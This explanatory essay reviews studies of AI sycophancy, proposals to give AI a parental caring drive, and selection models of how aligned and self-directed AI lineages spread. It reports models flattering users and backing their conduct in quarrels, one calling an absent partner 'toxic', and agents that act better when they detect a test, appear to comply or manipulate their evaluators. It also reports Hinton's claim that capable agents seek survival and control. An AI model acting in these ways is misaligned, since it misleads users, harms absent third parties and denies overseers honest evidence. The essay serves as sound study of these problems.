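So far, the person who gives approval has also been the person whose welfare is in question. Often someone else has more at stake. For example, when a man asks an assistant whether he was right to shout at his sister, only he can rate the answer.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often AI models and people endorse what someone has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models endorsed the user's conduct 49% more often than people did.

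The quarrels came from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 cases in which the readers had decided against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only cases with that verdict. The gap therefore measures how often the models departed from a clear human judgment, not how much models and people differ over quarrels in general.

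Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected a harmful act, such as forging a signature, models endorsed it 47% of the time on average. But a typical model took a clear position in only about 1,400 of some 6,600 replies, so it openly endorsed roughly one act in ten. These models are also older than those in the latest sycophancy tests, where the best models hardly ever agreed when they shouldn't have.

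Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test the effects of endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that forum readers had judged against them, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was instructed either to take their side or not to.

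In the live chats, people who got supportive replies felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human did not significantly change its effect.

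Participants still rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by these ratings would pick the supportive one, and fewer users would apologize.

The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in real conversations. When Claude encouraged a doubtful belief, the belief was most often about what a third person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. If that judgment is wrong, it may harm the partner, who has no chance to reply.

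The experiments compared support with criticism but included no neutral reply, so the difference in people's willingness to apologise could arise because criticism increases it, support reduces it, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, flattery had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the earlier difference. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as support. If so, a neutral chatbot is a mild version of the flattering one.

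An apology is not always due, either. Nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, and Cheng and colleagues explained in a 2025 preprint of the same work that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have been right to stand firm, and a person who is being mistreated can need the same support that a guilty one should not get. Most importantly, the experiments measured what participants intended to do. Nobody questioned the people they had quarrelled with, so it is not known how those people fared.

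### Why care for the user may stop with the user

Lorenz's hen helped a chick in distress only if she could hear it. A system that responds to approval has the same limit, because only the people who use it can approve. Someone the user merely talks about cannot smile, complain or click thumbs-down.

People can still consider someone who is absent, however. The forum readers had no cue from the other party either. They heard only the writer's side, which the writer had every reason to make sound good, and still sided with the absent person. They could do so because people can imagine an absent person's position, and because the writer's gratitude was not their reward. A language model may well be able to do the same, since it has read a great deal of text in which people reason this way. Whether it does depends partly on who judges its answers. A paid judge told to consider everyone affected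 could reward an answer that the user disliked.

Letting everyone affected give cues would not be enough. Suppose two flatmates fall out and each privately asks the same assistant about it. If it tells each that the other is to blame, both may rate it nine out of ten and keep quarrelling. If it asks each to consider the other's side, both may rate it seven and make up. Selection by ratings keeps the first kind of answer. Both flatmates could give cues, but each rated only their own conversation and was harmed by the other's.

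The problem is greater when the harm is spread over many strangers. If an assistant helps 10,000 people write job applications that make them sound a little better than they are, every applicant is pleased, and some get jobs. But employers gradually learn to trust applications less, so honest applicants are less likely to be believed, including those who never used the assistant. A judge would not mark down any single conversation because each does so little damage, and no victim could identify the one that hurt them. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, since an effect too small to matter to one user could still matter across hundreds of millions.

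Even a system that served its users' welfare would not avoid this entirely. It would often protect the man's relationship with his sister, because his life goes worse without her, but it would have much less reason to protect a stranger he will never meet. A reed warbler that works hard for its own brood does nothing for the brood in the next nest, and may take insects those chicks needed.

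## Proposals for caring machines and models of their selection, 2022 to 2026

Several writers have proposed building something like parental care into AI systems. Parents often act for a child's good even when the child protests, as when they give bitter medicine, so parental care is an attractive model for people who want machines to look after humans without trying to win their approval. For each proposal, an engineer would need to know what the machine's drive to care would respond to.

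### A mother and a baby in a simulation

*Recreating the caring drive*, a 2023 forum post, starts from the fact that some animals go to great lengths to care for their young. Hunger can rely on a signal as simple as blood sugar, but caring is harder because a parent has to recognise its baby, keep it out of danger and work out what it needs without access to its thoughts. The post suggests that evolution made mothers want good things to happen to their babies and left the details to the mothers' intelligence, rather than storing a separate routine for every situation. This would explain why people, and even stray animals in cities, still look after their young in surroundings their ancestors never experienced.

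The post proposes growing such a drive in a simulated world. An artificial agent first earns reward by staying alive. Then a weaker agent, the baby, appears, and the first agent, now the mother, is rewarded only for how long the baby survives. If the mother finds new ways to protect the baby, researchers would change the world around it to see whether the protection continues. They would also look inside the network for the parts responsible and try to rebuild the mechanism with humans in the baby's place.

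The drive would develop from a reward for survival time, which the post describes as a proxy. A very capable mother could earn the most reward by keeping the baby in something like frozen sleep. The hope is that training would find a simple, general form of care first, in an agent clever enough to look after a baby but not to find such tricks.

A small experiment on a different subject gives some reason for doubt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a single-celled creature steered by a controller with only 20 adjustable numbers. Controllers lasted longer near food, and mutated copies of the living ones replaced those that expired. In one version, a rough guidance system already brought the creature close to the food. Selection then settled on the first simple solution it reached, a constant backward push that happened to hold the creature just inside the feeding area without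 using the sensors. A controller that Shkolnikov built by hand to steer by the sensors did better and was a more general solution.

One commenter on the forum post thought it would be easier to train an AI directly to show caring behaviour. The author replied that good care may not look like care. A mother agent that shut her baby in a safe enclosure and guarded the only entrance would seem to have abandoned it, so a judge who scored how caring she looked would give her a low score. Another commenter suggested instructing a language model to love all humans as a parent loves a child, because the model has already learned the pattern from human writing. That might work well at first, but later training on ratings could change the behaviour.

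### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, brought the idea to a much wider audience at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025. He said that any capable AI agent would try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people should not expect to dominate it. According to Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), he knew of only one case of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts. Entrepreneur reported that he did not know how to do this technically. Over a year later, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that researchers still had no reliable method for doing it.

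Hinton has described maternal instinct in several ways, which would produce different machines. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Hejuan Zhao, he said that a mother cannot tolerate her baby's crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing, and that she genuinely cares. A machine that could not tolerate crying could stop it by feeding or sedating the baby. A machine rewarded for nurturing might keep nurturing someone who no longer needed it. Only genuine care is directed at the baby's welfare, and it is the hardest of the three to specify.

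In October 2026 Hinton again used crying as his example, this time to argue that the instinct could last. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports him saying that a mother might want to sleep when her baby cries but would not want to lose her instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. Likewise, a machine able to rewrite its own code should not want to delete its care. The argument works only if the mother values the baby apart from the cry, because a mother who merely disliked the noise would be relieved to lose the instinct.

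He also warned of what he called the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker's cheating in emissions tests. An AI system that detected a test might behave better during it, so developers could have trouble telling whether they had installed the instinct.

BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of Hinton's slides at a 2026 conference in Toronto included a broader aim for the machine, which should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Making people happy can conflict with helping them realize their potential. A tutor can make a pupil happy by praising a poor essay, but the pupil will write better if she hears what is wrong with it.

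The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to the idea of caring machines because caring in mammals depends on bodies, emotions and hormones, which computers lack. This is a strong objection to the claim that a machine could feel what a mother feels, but a weaker one to the claim that a machine could reliably use its own resources for people's good, because software might do the hormones' job another way. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents, for example, learned from an inherited liking for food without any body chemistry. But nobody has identified everything the hormones contribute, so an engineer who leaves them out can't be sure what else the machine will lack.

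Others doubt that the instinct exists in the form Hinton describes. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, points out that many women do not bond with their babies immediately, and research often finds that the bond forms over time. This counts against installing a ready-made instinct. But it may help the wider proposal, because a bond that grows through months of contact can draw on much more evidence than a baby's first cries.

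### What sympathy and approval respond to

The psychologist Gopnik's *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* is mainly about how people might raise AI systems, but its account of care also applies to AI systems that care for people. In this account, a carer extends her own interests to include the other's, whereas each party to a bargain gives up something to get something. A parent's task is to turn a creature that cannot make its own decisions into one that can, even if the child goes on to reject some of the parent's values.

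Gopnik also observes that people are bad at recognising their own goals. She would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she finds the scrolling irresistible, and social media algorithms trained to hold attention take advantage of this. A machine that cared in her sense would respond to people's ability to form and pursue their own goals. Flattery would not satisfy such a drive, but nobody has a simple way to measure that ability.

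Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain mechanisms behind prosocial behaviour, treats sympathy and approval as separate innate rewards. Sympathy makes it pleasant to think that someone you care about is doing well, and approval makes it pleasant to think that other people think well of you. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and only she notices, sympathy gives her a reason to speak up at once, while approval may give her a reason to keep quiet. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings has something like the approval reward without the sympathy reward.

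Even sympathy responds to what the carer believes about the other person rather than directly to that person's welfare, and people sometimes protect their own feelings by not asking after a sick friend. A machine rewarded in the same way might avoid finding out how its advice had turned out. And wanting approval can do good, as when a nurse reports her mistake because she wants the respect of honest colleagues.

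A commenter on *Recreating the caring drive* thought that the innate part of human parenting was quite simple. In this view, people find a crying baby mildly unpleasant to hear and a happy one pleasant to look at, and they learn most of the rest from their culture. The commenter doubted that a preference such as wanting the baby to smile would carry over well to a superintelligence. The post's author replied that a few simple preferences could not explain the intricate decisions parents make for about 25 years, often accepting tears now for a better life later. Both may be right, since culture could supply the judgment that the preferences lack. If so, copying only the innate preferences would leave out the judgment that makes parents good at caring.

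### Attachment to particular people

In an exchange about pets under the forum post, one commenter argued that people can satisfy their desire to care for small creatures with dogs and cats, which cost less than children and stay infant-like for longer. A powerful machine might likewise replace people with something that satisfied its caring drive more efficiently.

The author replied that this changes once a mother has a baby, because it is then very hard to persuade her to abandon the child for a cuter toy or to alter herself so that she no longer cares. The commenter agreed that this attachment is hard to break but said that people become just as attached to pets and will pay almost anything to keep them alive. The commenter expected that real children would come to seem disappointing if people could buy creatures without the drawbacks of today's pets, which scratch the furniture and can't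 learn to fish.

Attachment to an individual is one of the best replies to the worry that false or exaggerated cues could misdirect care. Unlike a gull offered a larger dummy egg, a parent who loves one child has a reason to refuse any substitute, even a more attractive one. But attachment itself begins with cues. In the forum post's account, the baby gives the right cues and is nearby when the mechanism starts to work. A cuckoo host that learns what its chicks look like from its first brood could become firmly attached to a cuckoo chick if one was in that brood.

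Selection also produces such loyalty only under certain conditions, such as when a mother cannot replace her baby. Suppose a simulated mother earns one point for each day that a baby in her care stays alive. Her sick baby can live another 20 days if she tends it, while a healthy new one would live 100. If she can replace the sick baby, she earns 100 points by abandoning it and only 20 by staying. If she can have only one baby, she earns 20 by staying and nothing by leaving. The forum post says more generally that training would never discover an "off switch" for care if the agent had no chance of another baby.

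AI companies are usually in the first situation, because a user who is difficult to help is one customer among millions. A market might select strongly for products that users become attached to, since attachment would keep them subscribing, but only weakly for products with anything like loyalty to their users. A developer could train a system on long relationships that it cannot exchange for easier ones, but competition might not reward the expense.

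Attachment also determines only who receives care. A father devoted to one daughter can still spoil her because he loves to see her smile. His devotion would be an excellent defence against a cuckoo, but it does much less against a cue he produces himself, such as her smile, unless he stays around long enough to see the effects of spoiling her and cares about them.

### Learning past the first cue

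After a few weeks, a parent can often tell whether a crying baby is tired or hungry, and may let a tired one fuss until it falls asleep. A language model starts with far more knowledge of people than a new parent has, so it might quickly learn to recognize when thanks are merely polite, or when a user who asks for reassurance needs a doctor.

As in the dispute over smiling faces, such knowledge helps only if something connects it to the drive. Shkolnikov's experiment includes a simple example. In another version of the simulated world, he swapped the left and right signals from the creature's food sensors halfway through. A controller that could no longer change followed the old rule and steered away from the food. A population that was still evolving acquired a new rule, because how long each controller lasted still depended on food, so those that misread the sensors disappeared sooner.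 Care would correct itself in the same way only if people's actual welfare, and not just their approval, affected which systems persist.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a related distinction in 2022 between valuing a thing and valuing one's own high evaluation of it. Suppose a father could take a pill that would make him permanently certain that his daughter was thriving. He would take it if he valued his own high evaluation of her life, but if he valued her, he would refuse, because the pill would stop him noticing when she needed help. An agent that values the thing itself uses its evaluations as evidence, so it has a reason to protect them from manipulation, including by itself.

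This is a strong reply to the fear that every machine with a measure of success will try to fool that measure. It also explains why the mother in Hinton's analogy keeps her instinct for the baby's sake. It is less clear whether selection would produce such an agent. The two fathers behave alike until someone offers them the pill. If training includes chances to fool the evaluation and rewards agents that take them, it will favour the first father. If no such chance comes up, training does not select between the two, and which one it produces may depend on the details of the network and the order of its training.

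Turner's distinction also leaves open whether the agent values the right thing. The commenter who raised pets pointed out that a superstimulus need not change anyone's desires. Ice cream satisfies an existing desire better than fruit does. A machine might sincerely value cheerful conversation with people and protect that value carefully, yet serve them badly.

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on expressions. Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an assistant could aim to increase a person's ability to affect their surroundings, a quantity called empowerment. Suppose a woman in a wheelchair can reach four rooms of her house, and a robot lets her reach seven by moving a box out of the corridor. On a simple version of the measure, the robot has helped whether or not she smiles, and it doesn't need to know which room she wants. This proposal is close to Gopnik's idea that carers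 foster autonomy. The measure would also count against neutering pets, which a commenter on the forum post gave as an example of care that overrides what the creature wants.

The ability to act is still a proxy. A tired person may want help sleeping more than access to three more rooms, and someone in despair may be safer with fewer options. A flatterer can leave all of a person's options open while making her choose badly among them. The measure would also have to account for what people know, because a man who wrongly believes a door is locked will not try it. Researchers can count the reachable squares in a simulated house, but counting the options in a career or a friendship would be much harder.

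### When helping humans pays

These replies concern how a caring system might work. Two draft papers from November 2026 mathematically model whether such systems would spread in competition with others.

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asked when this would be true. Their model divides AI systems into lineages, such as the successive versions of a model family. Each lineage consists of many instances, and an instance is enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. In each round of training and deployment, an instance brings in money and attention that go toward creating new instances.

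An "aligned" instance spends part of what it earns on a service to humans. A "self-directed" one spends everything on making more of itself. The definition covers behaviour only, so a system can be aligned without wanting anything for people. The model uses these symbols for a normal round:

- *m* is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance can pay for without human help.
- *c* is the fraction of *m* that an instance gives up by being aligned.
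- *B* is the reward humans give to an instance they favour, as a fraction of *m*.
- *s* is the accuracy of targeting, meaning the chance that humans reward an aligned instance. They reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.

On average, an aligned instance leaves *m*(1 − *c* + *sB*) new instances and a self-directed one leaves *m*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*). Subtracting the second from the first gives *m*((2*s* − 1)*B* − *c*). Lo and Zhao write *r* for 2*s* − 1, which is 0 when humans reward at random and 1 when they never make a mistake. The difference is then *m*(*rB* − *c*), so in a normal round aligned instances do at least as well as self-directed ones when

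*rB* ≥ *c*

For example, suppose *m* is 1, being aligned takes 10% of an instance's output, and the human reward is worth 20%. The table shows what 100 instances of each kind would leave behind.

| Targeting accuracy *s* | *rB* | From 100 aligned instances | From 100 self-directed instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 104 | 106 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 105 | 105 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 106 | 104 |
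| 100% | 0.20 | 110 | 100 |

At 75% accuracy, the reward exactly offsets the 10% that alignment takes. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative spreads if the relative's benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Accurate targeting returns the benefit to the lineages that helped, so it takes the place of the kinship that restrains begging nestlings.

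In the first row, random rewards select for no alignment because humans are equally generous to aligned and unaligned instances, while only the aligned ones have given anything up.

Shared benefits don't help the aligned lineage compete, for the same reason. Suppose it runs a public health service that makes people richer, and people then buy 10% more AI of every kind. The aligned lineage's 90 new instances become 99, while its rival's 100 become 110. After one round the aligned lineage is still nine-tenths as large as its rival, and after 20 such rounds it would be about 12% as large. Without the service, people would be worse off and the rival would earn less, but providing it gives the aligned lineage no advantage over the rival.

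### Restoring systems after a shared failure

Lo and Zhao's main result concerns alignment that brings no net benefit in normal times. Instances of one lineage share software, data and equipment, so one fault can disable all of them. Lo and Zhao call this a shock and give it a probability of *p* per round. Afterwards, humans can restore the instances they favour. Each favoured instance leaves *h*_H instances through human restoration, and each instance leaves *h*_A through the lineage's own efforts.

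In a shock, an aligned instance leaves *rh*_H more successors than a self-directed one. Because this difference is never negative, alignment does at least as well in both kinds of round when *rB* ≥ *c*. Suppose that humans give no rewards in normal rounds, target restoration perfectly, and are the only ones who can restore anything. A lineage with no aligned instances would grow fastest until the first shock, then disappear because nobody would restore it. A wholly aligned lineage would survive but grow slowly. Selection favours a mixture in which the aligned share is *p*/*c*, capped at 100%. With a shock in 2% of rounds and an alignment cost of 10%, that share is 20%.

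Mistakes reduce it quickly, because self-directed instances then get restored without having helped anyone. If all else stays the same, Lo and Zhao's formula gives these shares:

| Targeting accuracy | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | about 15% |
| 90% | about 8% |
| 85% or less | 0% |

Self-reliance has a similar effect. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours zero alignment in this example once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can. Boran (2026) reports that Hinton wants AI mothers instead of AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". That reasoning is awkward in Lo and Zhao's model, where people sustain alignment by deciding which systems to bring back. An AI mother that nobody could fire would have to stay caring for some other reason, such as a lack of less caring rivals. Boran criticises the maternal picture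 and wants governance and accountability instead.

Lo and Zhao show several ways the favourable conditions could disappear. A lineage can spend its earnings on its own backup systems. If human targeting is 95% accurate and alignment takes 10% of output, each unit spent on alignment yields 9 units of human restoration. Once a unit spent on backup yields more than 9, selection switches entirely to backup and the aligned share drops to zero. Growth alone can have the same effect, because a fixed amount of human help is divided among more instances.

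People may also stop targeting, because checking what a system really did takes effort and those who don't check still benefit from other people's checking. If everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among humans favours those who make no effort. In the model this happens through differences in human population growth, which would take generations, but in practice people could simply stop reading the evaluations.

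When people directly control which systems may run, strong penalties based on imperfect evaluation can favour systems that only appear to comply. The effects of control may also fade after it ends. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, alignment takes 5% of a system's output, and people help all systems equally once control ends. Over 50 rounds, roughly one human generation, the size of the fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed rival falls to about 8% of what it was.

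Some alignment may not be enough for people, either. Lo and Zhao add a simple model of human population growth, in which aligned activity helps people, self-directed activity harms them, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. In one set of 1,000 simulated histories that differed only in when the shocks happened, alignment reached the level that people needed within ten human generations in 52%.

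### Matching what the environment rewards

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied how a lineage should divide its instances between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct when no instance can do both. In their main example, 80% of generations reward the task and 20% reward good conduct. All instances in a generation face the same outcome, and only those that took the rewarded action leave successors.

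A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. Suppose each successful copy leaves two successors, and a lineage of 100 copies goes through four generations that reward the task and one that rewards conduct.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Copies after five generations |
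|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 210 |
| 80% | 262 |
| 50% | 100 |

The lineage grows fastest when it divides its copies in proportion to how often each behavior is rewarded, with 80% on the task and 20% on conduct. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). As in Lo and Zhao's model, the mixture helps the lineage grow by protecting it from a failure that would hit every copy at once.

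Brennan and colleagues caution that such matching is alignment only to the extent that the environment rewards appropriate behavior. A badly designed or manipulated environment shapes a lineage as effectively as a good one. If people reward a comforting falsehood in 80% of generations and the truth in 20%, the fastest-growing lineage will tell the falsehood 80% of the time.

The result could be more extreme for conversational systems. Matching depends on all copies facing the same outcome, but an assistant's copies talk to different people, who mostly judge them separately. Brennan and colleagues show that when every copy faces its own independent judge, a lineage grows fastest by always taking the action that is rewarded more often. If 60% of users prefer the comforting answer, selection would favour giving it every time, unless the system can tell which users want the truth. The models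 that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to make that kind of distinction.

They also tested how long learned conduct lasts in small neural networks. They first trained the networks in an environment where humans sometimes rewarded the task and sometimes rewarded conduct, then moved them to one that rewarded only the task. They measured how often each network broke rules that humans had never rewarded it for breaking. One network that kept training on its whole history broke them about 12% of the time after roughly 21 exposures to each situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke them over 97% of the time after three or four exposures. So a caring disposition may also need continued practice, or at least later training that does not reward its opposite.

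### What the models assume

The condition *rB* ≥ *c* can be checked by hand, which is useful because Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of their mathematical results. It is much harder to apply to real systems, because nobody has good estimates of the cost of alignment, the accuracy of targeting or the frequency of shared failures. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They assume that copies of a lineage choose independently. If all the copies acted together, a lineage could not protect itself by mixing. They also mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours, although by their own calculations the change could take many human generations.

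Their targeting accuracy also hides much of the problem of cues. It includes every mistake people make in telling helpful systems from selfish ones, but its minimum in the model is one half, so people are at worst indifferent between the two. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. Suppose self-directed systems flatter people, and people reward them 60% of the time and aligned systems only 40%. Then *r* is −0.2, and in the earlier example 100 aligned instances would leave 98 successors while 100 flatterers would leave 112. Larger rewards would widen the gap, so a public eager to support good AI would do more harm than one that cared less.

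Brennan and colleagues assume that the rewarded action in each generation does not depend on what the copies do. This assumption holds when the weather determines the reward, and perhaps when a court applying a settled law does, but not when a user's approval does, because an assistant can change what people approve of by talking to them. They acknowledge that their model leaves out systems that manipulate their evaluators or change the criteria for judging them. The model also gives the agent only two actions, so an agent that is unsure what would be good for someone cannot ask.
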